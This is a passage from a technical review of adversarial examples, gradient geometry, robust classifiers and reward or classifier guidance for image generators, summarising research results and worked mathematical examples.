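The added terms are zero on the surface, so F equals f there, but the slope of F in the direction v_1 is c_1(u), which can take any value. The full proof joins such patches together smoothly. Two scorers can therefore give every real image the same score, and so have identical test results, even though gradient ascent on each would move the same photograph in quite different directions.

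Anders and colleagues also did this to real classifiers. They retrained networks until gradient maps for unseen images showed the number 42. Classification accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

The theorem establishes which scorers could exist, but training may not produce all of them. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models, whose internal activations also lie near a low-dimensional surface, in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. They studied the J-lens, a tool that uses averaged derivatives to read concepts from those activations. As the theorem would suggest, they could erase concepts from the tool's readings without changing the model's outputs. But when they removed the off-manifold part of an unaltered model's derivatives, the tool worked much worse, which would not have happened if that part were random. They describe off-manifold behaviour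 as "not arbitrary", because regularisation and the network's limited capacity help to shape it. With image classifiers, Anders and colleagues found that removing the off-manifold part made gradient maps less noisy, so the amount of useful information in that part may differ between kinds of network.

Many of Szegedy's altered digits also fooled networks they weren't designed for. This is harder to explain as a leftover from the random starting weights, because two networks that start from different weights should have unrelated leftovers, and a change designed for one should rarely work on the other. The networks must therefore have learned something in common from the data.

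### A boundary tilted towards the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, training can play a part. The image manifold can be pictured as a sheet of paper with black dots on the left and white dots on the right, and the boundary between the classes as a card standing upright between them. If the card is tilted until it lies almost flat against the paper, but still crosses it along the same line, every dot stays on the correct side, but the card now passes just above or below it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) points out that this tilting also turns the gradient away from the image manifold, since the gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary.

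This also happens when the data are nearly flat. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. A linear classifier that relies mainly on the first direction has a weight vector tilted 9 degrees towards the second. Increasing the tilt to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the images, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image and raises the low-variance direction's share of the gradient's squared length from about 2% to 98%.

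One reason training tilts the boundary is overfitting. A classifier can use slight differences in a low-variance direction to get the last few training images right, even if those differences don't help it classify new images. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, this happened when regularisation was weak, and stronger regularisation reduced the tilt. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so for deep networks the tilted card is an analogy.

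The low-variance direction may also carry real information, in which case the most accurate classifier has a tilted boundary too.

### Fine patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs are full of features that predict the correct label, but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. The paper calls these features useful but non-robust. A cat's ears are a robust feature, because they still predict the label after an attacker has changed the image slightly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

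The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether adversarial changes contain anything a network can learn from. The researchers picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, since one picture of a dog may be labelled "cat" and another "ship". The researchers then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

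In a stricter version, each image's new label depended on its original class, so all the dogs might be relabelled as cats. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would do worse than chance on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version.

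The second network learned from the adversarial changes how to classify unaltered photographs, so the changes must have contained patterns that real cats and ships also have, not just noise or leftovers from the first network's random start. This would also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five kinds of network on the relabelled images. The kinds that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

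A second experiment also supports this. The group rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an already robust network used. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so standard training doesn't produce fragile networks on every data set.

A mathematical example from the same paper shows why a predictive pattern can dominate the gradient even if it is barely visible. Suppose the images of two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier is then linear, with weights

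w = Σ⁻¹ μ

Suppose cat and dog images differ in only two features. Shape averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A fine texture averages 0.01 in cats and −0.01 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two features distinguish cats from dogs equally well, but the best possible classifier weights each one by its cat average divided by its variance. Shape gets a weight of 1/1 = 1 and texture gets 0.01/0.0001 = 100, so the gradient is almost entirely texture, even with no trace of the classifier's random starting weights. Raising the texture by 0.02 takes it from the dog average to the cat average. If ascent continues until the score has risen by 50, the texture has moved by about 0.5, or 50 standard deviations, which puts the image far outside the range of real cats even though the classifier learned the texture from real images.

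Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and that a new network can't learn to classify from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Leftover initial values could well produce such blind spots.

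### Errors among realistic images

If the gradient's off-manifold part were the whole problem, a scorer would be reliable as long as the search stayed on the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on images whose manifold they knew. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, varying position, slant, size and rotation, so for any altered image they could search for the closest image the same process could have made.

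For ordinary adversarial examples, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. This shows that the gradient isn't confined to the manifold, but not that it avoids the manifold, because a random change would have done almost the same. The images have 784 pixels, and with the font and letter fixed, only about six numbers describe the possible variations. On average, a random direction therefore has less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

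Stutz and colleagues then changed the variables that generate an image, within limits, until the classifier misclassified it. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, they approximated the manifold with a generator trained for each class. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in every data set, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Some of the images were not strictly realistic because the trained generators were imperfect, but the computer-made letters did not have this problem.

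When the classifiers were trained on more images, up to 40,000, they made fewer errors on the test set and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are the classifier's usual mistakes, found by searching for them. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often regardless of the amount of training data, which would be expected if they exploit directions that extra training images provide little information about.

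### What a generator can and can't prevent

These explanations are compatible, and each may hold in different directions of pixel space, depending on how much real images vary in that direction and whether the variation predicts the label. Linearity applies in every case, since it describes how small changes add up whatever their source. If a scorer's output is largely unconstrained in almost every direction, that may also explain why Salvatore and colleagues measured such high-dimensional class regions.

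| Variation of real images in a direction | What shapes the scorer's gradient there | What a faithful generator should do |
|---|---|---|
| none | initial weights and regularisation | block changes in that direction |
| slight, unrelated to the label | overfitting | keep changes small |
| slight, but predictive of the label | inconspicuous patterns in real images | keep changes small, but still allow one class's pattern to replace another's |
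| wide | what the scorer has learned about visible content, mistakes included | leave the mistakes in place |

The first row follows from the chain rule. When gradient ascent acts on a generator's input z, the gradient is

Jᵀ ∇r(x), with x = G(z)

where the columns of the matrix J are the directions in which a small change to z can move the image. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the reward gradient perpendicular to all of them. The version of BigGAN with 128 inputs and 49,152 output values therefore blocks at least 49,024 directions at every step. It also weakens the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Matching the signs of n equal weights works √n times better than choosing them at random, and √n falls from about 222 for the pixels to about 11 for the inputs, if the reward is roughly linear in z. A diffusion model offers no such guarantee, because its starting noise is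 as large as the image. It may shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient without removing it.

Restricting the directions in which the image can move is not enough for low-variance directions, because normal and absurd values can lie in the same direction. In the example with cats and dogs, a texture of 0.01 is normal and a texture of 0.5 is absurd. A generator can rule out the second only if it assigns extreme textures a very low probability and the search avoids improbable images. Even then, the search can give a dog the texture of a cat, which raises the reward for "cat" although a person still sees a dog. This substitution becomes easier as the generator gets better at reproducing fine detail.

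A generator also helps only on the kinds of images the scorer was trained on. If the generator makes paintings and the scorer was trained only on photographs, an image can be typical of the generator and still get an unreliable score.

The on-manifold examples most clearly show the limit of using a generator to prevent adversarial images. Stutz and colleagues found them by following a gradient through a generator, which is the same procedure as optimising a reward in noise space. Such a search can end at a realistic image that the scorer gets wrong, and a better generator wouldn't prevent that.

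## Making the scorer robust instead

No generator can correct a scorer's mistakes, so the main alternative is to optimise the pixels directly and change the scorer. If following the scorer's gradient made an image look more like a real cat, plain gradient ascent would draw one. Another approach needs less compute: it keeps the scorer and changes how its gradient reaches the pixels.

### Adversarial training

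Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss L over labelled images. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as possible:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label of x. The computer alternates between the two problems. For each batch of photographs, it first holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels to find a harmful δ. It then holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights so that the network classifies them correctly.

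A linear scorer shows why this changes the gradient. An attacker who can move the image a distance ε can lower w·x by ε‖w‖, and

‖w‖² = ‖w_P‖² + ‖w_⊥‖²

where w_⊥ is the part of the weights perpendicular to the data. Ordinary training leaves w_⊥ alone. Under attack, w_⊥ makes the scorer easier to fool and adds no accuracy, so adversarial training shrinks it.

Fine patterns that predict the label also lose their value. In the earlier cat and dog example, the most accurate classifier gave shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 100, so the average cat scores 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. An attacker with ε = 0.05 can lower that score by 0.05 × √(1² + 100²), or about 5, which makes the classifier label the cat a dog. With weights of 1 and 0, the average cat scores only 1, but the attack lowers the score by just 0.05. The robust scorer ignores texture, which is half of its evidence, so it is less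 accurate on unaltered photographs.

### Images from a single classifier

Attacks on robust classifiers tend to make changes that people can see. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows boats that an adversarially trained network mistook for cars after the attack added wheel-like shapes. Researchers call gradients that produce such changes perceptually aligned.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made images using the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier. They trained a standard ImageNet network against image changes with a total length of up to ε = 3, using seven ascent steps per weight update. To make an image of a class, they took 60 ascent steps on the class probability and kept the image within a distance of 40 of its starting point.

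The group shrank the photographs of each class to 56 × 56 pixels, fitted a normal distribution to them, drew a sample and enlarged it to use as the starting image instead of noise. Such a sample is mathematically a random blend of the class's photographs, so it already has typical colours and a rough layout, with no fine noise for the ascent to remove.

The results were varied and mostly recognisable. The same procedure also filled in missing parts of photographs, turned apples into oranges and added realistic detail to line drawings of animals.

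Two standard measures of image quality rank the robust classifier and BigGAN differently. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns varied labels to the images. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, BigGAN's 233 and real photographs 332. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a network's internal activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over to the classifier behind the Inception Score. The FID, on which BigGAN does much better, is therefore the fairer comparison.

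The ImageNet classifier used to make these images was only 45% accurate. Another robust network, trained to tell horses from zebras, appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and optimising zebra images towards "horse" failed to turn the zebras into horses.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the effect to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the scorer responds less to changes that lead away from the data manifold than to changes along it. If u is faint random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, the reward changes by about ∇r·u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇r‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, it is σ²‖∇r_off‖². The ratio

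‖∇r_off‖² / ‖∇r‖²

is therefore both the scorer's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise and the share of its gradient that points off the manifold. For faint noise, a robust scorer in this sense and a scorer with an on-manifold gradient are the same thing.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, so it is less obvious why it should produce such scorers. Srinivas and colleagues study a related method, which adds a penalty λ‖∇r‖² to the loss. The penalty splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. A network needs some on-manifold slope to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part lowers accuracy, but it can reduce the off-manifold part without losing accuracy.

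They tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed. At these intermediate strengths, the classifier's gradient looked most like the ∇log p of a diffusion model. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply and the gradient looked less like the diffusion model's. The most robust network is therefore not necessarily the best one for making images. They have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

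Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is nonzero only in the parts of an image that carry information about its class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the gradient is zero in the background. Gradient ascent on even a perfect classifier therefore would not make the background believable, whereas a generator has learned to produce believable backgrounds.

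### Where robust classifiers still fail

Starting the optimisation from random noise is a harder test. When Salvatore and colleagues tried this with a CIFAR-10 network that had 71% robust accuracy, they got recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer, but not of the other seven classes. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, and one with 43% produced nothing recognisable. Robust ImageNet networks produced textures and parts of objects.

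The starting point probably explains much of the difference from Santurkar's results. Adversarial training covers only images within ε of a photograph, and Santurkar used ε = 3. An image of 150,528 uniformly random values typically lies at least √(150,528/12) = 112 from any given photograph, and nothing in the training controls the gradient that far out.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, extend the training to such regions. They take the classifier's raw class outputs f_1(x), f_2(x), … and use

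log( exp f_1(x) + exp f_2(x) + … )

as a measure of how real an image is. During training, they run gradient ascent on this number from unrelated images, then teach the network to give the results a low value and real photographs a high one. They also train it adversarially on the labels in the usual way. Nguyen and colleagues had retrained networks on fooling images in 2014, but in separate rounds. Yin's version makes new ones throughout training.

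On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the images matched the quality of those from VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator, and beat those from two diffusion models. Plain gradient ascent on a classifier can therefore produce good images, but this classifier had to learn what real images look like as well as how to label them, so it is as much a generative model as a robust scorer.

Robustness doesn't make a scorer agree with people either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They searched BigGAN's inputs because earlier pixel-space images that made robust networks disagree were often unrecognisable. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

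Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. An average of about 50% was inevitable, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice. The comparison with 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the images, is more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust scorer and a generator together can thus still produce images that the scorer and people classify differently. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) likewise found that searching a generator's inputs with a robust classifier can drift in directions only weakly aligned with real images. (Robust classifiers can also guide a diffusion model, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) proposes.)

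### Hand-made priors

Researchers have also kept ordinary scorers and added simple rules about what images look like. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reviews the main ones. One rule penalises total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image slightly at every step. Both suppress real edges as well as noise.

Jitter shifts the image at random before each step, so a pattern has to work in many positions to keep raising the reward. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), jitter gives crisp images but leaves unnatural colours and repeated fragments that don't form a sensible whole.

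Fourier parametrisation writes the image as a sum of waves and runs the ascent on the waves' strengths and positions, scaled so that broad waves change faster than fine ones. This changes which images the ascent reaches first without ruling any out. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes this as more successful than penalties, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found far more energy in the fine waves of images made this way than in those of natural images. Both works use a stricter version that fixes every wave's strength at a natural value and optimises only its position.

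### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognisable pictures out of ordinary CLIP networks, with no generator and no extra training. They write the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( P_1 + P_2 + … + P_224 )

where P_r is a small image of r × r pixels, enlarged to 224 × 224 before the addition. P_1 is a single colour for the whole picture, and P_224 has a separate value for every pixel. The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent changes all 224 components at once.

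The reward is the CLIP similarity between the image and a text, summed over three CLIP networks and 32 altered copies of the image. Each copy has added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels in each direction. A run of 100 steps takes a few seconds on one graphics processor.

Four runs on the prompt "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gave different but coherent landscapes with plumes of smoke. The method also filled in a masked city skyline and produced national flags that were recognisable but "far from perfect". It recovered a picture's main subject, colours and style from only the 512 numbers of its CLIP vector. CLIP also responds to written words, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the ascent from writing the prompt in the image.

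They judged quality mostly by eye. In one illustrated comparison, plain pixel ascent produced noise, the altered copies and extra CLIP networks produced some structure, and the multi-resolution sum produced a natural-looking picture. They did not collect human ratings or calculate FID. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason.

The only numerical test was of the power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's variation occurs at each scale. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the fineness of the pattern, and it fell at the same rate in the generated images. This is weak evidence, because summing the components would produce a similar rate even if the gradient were pure noise.

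Each value in P_r controls a block of about (224/r)² pixels. It adds up the gradient over the block and then moves the whole block, so a smooth pattern grows about (224/r)² times as fast as it would with separate pixels. A pattern that needs at least k × k pixels can appear only in P_k and the finer components, so its total speed-up is

(224/k)² + (224/(k + 1))² + … + 1 ≈ 224²/k

when k is much smaller than 224. If the pixel gradient is equally strong at every scale, a pattern's strength after one step falls as 1/k, and its power, the square of its strength, falls as 1/k². This is the slope of natural images, and CLIP has contributed nothing to it.

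The same calculation shows why the parametrisation works as a hand-made prior. Broad shapes and colours grow much faster than fine noise, and the ascent stops after 100 steps. The parametrisation doesn't rule out any image, since its components contain 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image, and P_224 alone could form any picture. The shifts and added noise instead change the reward, since a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the components nor these changes are sufficient alone. Neither contains any information about volcanoes, so that part of the picture must come from CLIP.

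### Flattening the reward

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and for a human-preference model it would probably require a larger network and more votes. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the preference model unchanged and calculate its gradient at a slightly different point. They use the gradient to train a diffusion model's weights, and treat the reward hacking that often follows such training as an adversarial attack by the generator on the preference model.

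Their flattened reward is the lowest reward within a distance ρ of the image:

r_flat(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ )

One method flattens the reward during training. At each step, it moves the generated image x a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward r fastest, then uses the reward's gradient at that point. For small ρ, the flattened reward is about r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so an image loses more reward if r changes steeply around it. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly to lower the reward, generates an image, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights.

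Flattening helps only if the gradient changes over the distance ρ. With a linear reward, the gradient is w at both points, so the off-manifold part w_⊥ is unchanged. The method therefore can't remove this kind of adversarial direction, which adversarial training does shrink in the linear example.

Kim and Sim tested whether steepness is correlated with reward hacking by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference model HPSv2 and measuring how far the reward fell over the distance ρ. The steeper the reward became during training, the lower the images scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Steepness and these scores both change during training, so the correlations don't show that steepness causes the decline.

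They then added flattening to several existing methods that train a generator on a reward gradient. AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune differ mainly in which sampling steps the gradient passes through. Each cell below gives the HPSv2.1 score, which is close to the training target, followed by the PickScore.

| Generator and method | Before training | Ordinary gradient | Flattened reward |
|---|---|---|---|
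| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 23.57 / 20.55 | 24.93 / 20.21 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 23.57 / 20.55 | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
| SDXL, DRTune | 28.92 / 22.56 | 32.36 / 22.78 | 33.74 / 22.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | 30.48 / 22.40 | 31.31 / 22.33 | 31.86 / 22.41 |

Both scores improved in every case. The largest gain, with AlignProp, is not clear evidence that flattening prevents reward hacking. Ordinary AlignProp raised its own target by only 1.4 points, while ReFL raised it by 11.4 on the same generator, so AlignProp seems to have been optimising poorly. The Stable Diffusion 3 result looks more like reward hacking, because ordinary training raised HPSv2.1 and lowered PickScore. Flattening reversed the fall in PickScore, but the changes were tiny.

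It is also unclear how much the image half of the method contributes. It worked best with ρ = 0.01. If ρ is the length of the whole change to the image, as the formula states, each of the 3.1 million values in a 1024 × 1024 image moves by about 0.000006, far less than a single colour step of about 0.004. The reward gradient would have to vary extremely sharply to differ much over that distance. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, flattening only the image raised HPSv2.1 from 31.31 to 31.50, and values of ρ ten times larger or smaller left it slightly below 31.31. Flattening only the weights raised it to 32.01, so most of the benefit in this test may come from the weights.

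PickScore is an imperfect check on HPSv2 because both are derived from CLIP and may share its weaknesses. The ImageReward score, which does not come from a CLIP-derived model, also rose in the Stable Diffusion 3 test, from 1.162 to 1.212. Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images, but consider that group too small for firm conclusions.

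## Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model can supply the believable backgrounds that even an ideal classifier's gradient leaves out. To guide it towards a chosen class, the sampler adds a push from a classifier at each step, and Bayes' rule gives the right push. Write y for the label "cat". At noise level t,

p_t(x_t | y) = p_t(x_t) · p_t(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

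∇log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p_t(y | x_t)

The denoiser supplies ∇log p_t(x_t) through Tweedie's formula. The added term is the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" given the noisy image. If both terms are exact, the sampler produces ordinary cats, as varied as those in the training data, because it isn't maximising anything. However, ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, and the added term requires the probability of "cat" given a noisy one.

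### Classifiers trained on noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol solved this in 2021 by training a classifier on noisy ImageNet photographs, with the noise level as an extra input. They also multiplied its gradient by a scale s. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* explains that this scaling corresponds to replacing p(y | x_t) with p(y | x_t)^s, so a larger s gives more typical but less varied images.

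Classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier, has mostly replaced this method. One network learns to denoise both with and without the label, and the sampler extrapolates from the unlabelled prediction through the labelled one. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these predictions corresponds to the classifier term. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) calls classifier-free guidance the standard way to steer generation, but finds that when the data form a curved set, strong guidance also makes samples drift away from it. Classifier-free guidance also works only with the kinds of input the network was trained on, so it can't use a new scorer.

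The earlier linear example shows why training on noise should improve a classifier's gradient. Training on clean images leaves w_⊥, the part of the weights perpendicular to the data, unchanged. Noise has a random component in every direction, so on noisy images w_⊥ adds random errors to the score, which training can reduce by shrinking w_⊥. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise barely helped against attacks, but their noise was no larger than the attack, while diffusion noise can be large enough to hide the image.

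*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* combines noise with adversarial training. The researchers added noise to each photograph, attacked it for up to seven steps within a distance of 0.5, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Otherwise, the noise and a full attack together could overwhelm the classifier early in training. They used the trained classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, which already took the class label as an input. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

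| Guidance, ImageNet at 128 × 128 | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| robust noise-trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all. Robust training added little and made the images somewhat less varied. People still chose the robust classifier's images more often when they compared 200 pairs, each generated from the same random seed. Across 5,018 judgements, they preferred the robust classifier's image in 40.4% and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and had no preference in the rest.

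### Guidance with an ordinary scorer

Training a noise-aware scorer for every new reward is expensive, and people can hardly vote on images that are mostly noise. Training-free guidance uses an existing scorer instead. At each step, the denoiser turns the noisy image x_t into the one-step clean estimate, written x̂_0 below, and the scorer rates that estimate. Backpropagation then runs through the scorer and the denoiser to find how x_t should change:

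push = s · ∇r( x̂_0(x_t) ), with the gradient taken with respect to x_t

Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Universal Guidance both work this way. The formula is a shortcut, because sampling exactly from the reward-tilted distribution would require averaging exp(r) over every clean image that could lie behind x_t, whereas the shortcut scores the average image. In the earlier data set of one black and one white picture, the scorer would at first be rating a grey picture that isn't in the data. (DOODL, a method that optimises the starting noise, avoids the one-step estimate for this sort of reason.)

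Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that this kind of guidance can achieve a good score without producing the right picture. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird" with a ResNet-50 classifier trained on clean photographs. The classifier's loss swung up and down early in sampling and then fell quickly. Even in a run that produced the wrong picture, the loss fell to the level of real photographs of the bird.

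To see what each classifier's gradient contained, they removed the diffusion model and took 1,000 gradient steps on an image with a random background. The result visibly resembled the target, a cockerel or a goldfinch, when they used the noise-trained classifier but not when they used the ResNet-50. They lowered the noise-trained classifier's noise-level input at every step, which may have helped broad shapes form before details.

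Their explanation is that noise smooths the classifier. Suppose a loss ℓ lies between 0 and C but may jump abruptly. Averaged over noise of standard deviation σ, it becomes

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σ · noise)

and its slope can't exceed C√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8C/σ, in any direction. More noise therefore means a gentler slope. This is a weak guarantee for large images. With σ = 1 and 150,528 values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, and the bound then allows the loss to change by 1.2C, more than its whole range. A noise-trained classifier also only approximates the averaged loss. The pictures are better evidence than the bound.

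Averaging over noisy copies of the clean estimate could smooth an ordinary scorer in the same way, but an image has so many dimensions that this would take far too many copies. Shen and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over ten randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly masked copies, much as Fort and Whitaker later did without a diffusion model. With this change, the target's colour and shape began to appear in the 1,000-step test, even with the ResNet-50. The extra copies raised the time per sampling step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the scorer was much smaller than the diffusion model.

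The full method combined these copies with an adaptive step size. One CLIP network guided the images, and a larger one was used to measure how well they matched the text. The method scored 27.7, compared with 25.7 for Universal Guidance and 25.9 for FreeDoM, which it builds on. These scores don't separate the effect of the copies from that of the step size, and the two CLIP networks may share weaknesses. Shen and colleagues accept that adversarial gradients can't be completely eliminated without further training.

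Another remedy, which doesn't change the scorer, is to add some noise back after a guided step and repeat the step, giving the denoiser another chance to correct the image. Shen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these repeats bring the distribution of samples closer to the correct one. Universal Guidance repeats every step this way, but in Shen and colleagues' comparison it still sometimes produced badly shaped objects.

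### What happens to the off-manifold part

Guo and colleagues study a simpler case, in which the clean data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space. They ask whether guidance keeps the finished samples in that subspace.

They first consider adding the gradient ∇r(x_t) at each step without passing it through the denoiser. Suppose the reward is g·x and the vector g is perpendicular to the subspace. Every real image then has a reward of zero, so the reward gives no basis for guiding samples toward one real image over another. Their Proposition 1 states that if the added push is always at least b_0 times g, the average sample ends up at Cg, with C greater than e^(−5/2) b_0, or about 0.08b_0.

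The proof depends on the noise schedule. The denoiser pulls the sample back towards the subspace with strength 1/h(t), where h(t) is the noise variance when time t remains. The proof sets h(t) = 1 − e^(−√t). With the more usual h(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which also matches the proof's sampling equation, the pull grows like 1/t near the end of sampling. Sampling with an exact denoiser and infinitely small steps would then remove the offset completely.

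Real samplers take a limited number of steps, and then an offset can remain. Take a sampler that moves a fraction ε of the way to the clean estimate at each step and then adds ηg. The clean estimate has no part outside the subspace, so an offset n outside it changes at each step to

n_new = (1 − ε) n + ηg

and settles at ηg/ε. With ε = 0.1, the finished sample is ten pushes away from the subspace.

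Guo and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that taking the gradient through the clean estimate avoids this. Split the noisy image into a part x_∥ inside the subspace and a part x_⊥ outside it. Clean images have nothing outside, so x_⊥ is pure noise with variance σ_t², and the outside part of ∇log p_t is −x_⊥/σ_t². Tweedie's formula then gives

outside part of x̂_0 = ( x_⊥ − σ_t² · x_⊥/σ_t² ) / √a_t = 0

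The inside part of x̂_0 depends only on x_∥. Changing x_⊥ therefore has no effect on the clean estimate or its reward, and the gradient in those directions is zero. In matrix form, if the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the Jacobian of x̂_0 is A M Aᵀ for some d × d matrix M, and the push is proportional to

A Mᵀ Aᵀ g

Aᵀ discards the part of g outside the subspace, and the final multiplication by A gives a vector inside it.

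The earlier scorer gives weights of 1.5 and 0.7 to two pixels that always match. The denoiser's estimate depends only on the pixels' average, so the gradient taken through the denoiser brightens both pixels equally, in proportion to the average weight of 1.1.

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of data within the subspace, but it requires an exact denoiser. It also covers only directions in which the data don't vary at all. To see what happens where they vary slightly, one can use a formula from Shen and colleagues. Up to a factor that depends only on the noise level, the push equals

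Cov[x_0 | x_t] ∇r(x̂_0)

where the gradient is now taken with respect to x̂_0, and Cov[x_0 | x_t] describes how much the possible clean images behind x_t differ from one another in each direction. The denoiser therefore weakens the reward gradient wherever those images agree.

In the earlier cat and dog example, the most accurate classifier gave shape a weight of 1 and a fine texture a weight of 100. Shape had a standard deviation of 1, and texture had a standard deviation of 0.01. Early in sampling, x_t contains almost no information, so the possible clean images vary as much as the data do. Multiplying the weights by the variances gives 1 × 1 = 1 for shape and 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for texture. This changes the push from almost entirely texture to almost entirely shape, in exactly the same proportion as the differences in shape and texture between cats and dogs.

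The effect fades as sampling proceeds. Once the noise is well below 0.01, it no longer hides the texture, and the reward gradient passes through almost unchanged. After that, only the denoiser keeps the texture within its normal range.

### The penalty that guidance adds

A push can move an image far beyond the range of the data without leaving the subspace. Guo and colleagues' Theorem 2 describes what limits this distance. In each round, their method generates a batch of images, computes the reward gradient at the batch's average, and uses that fixed gradient to guide the next batch.

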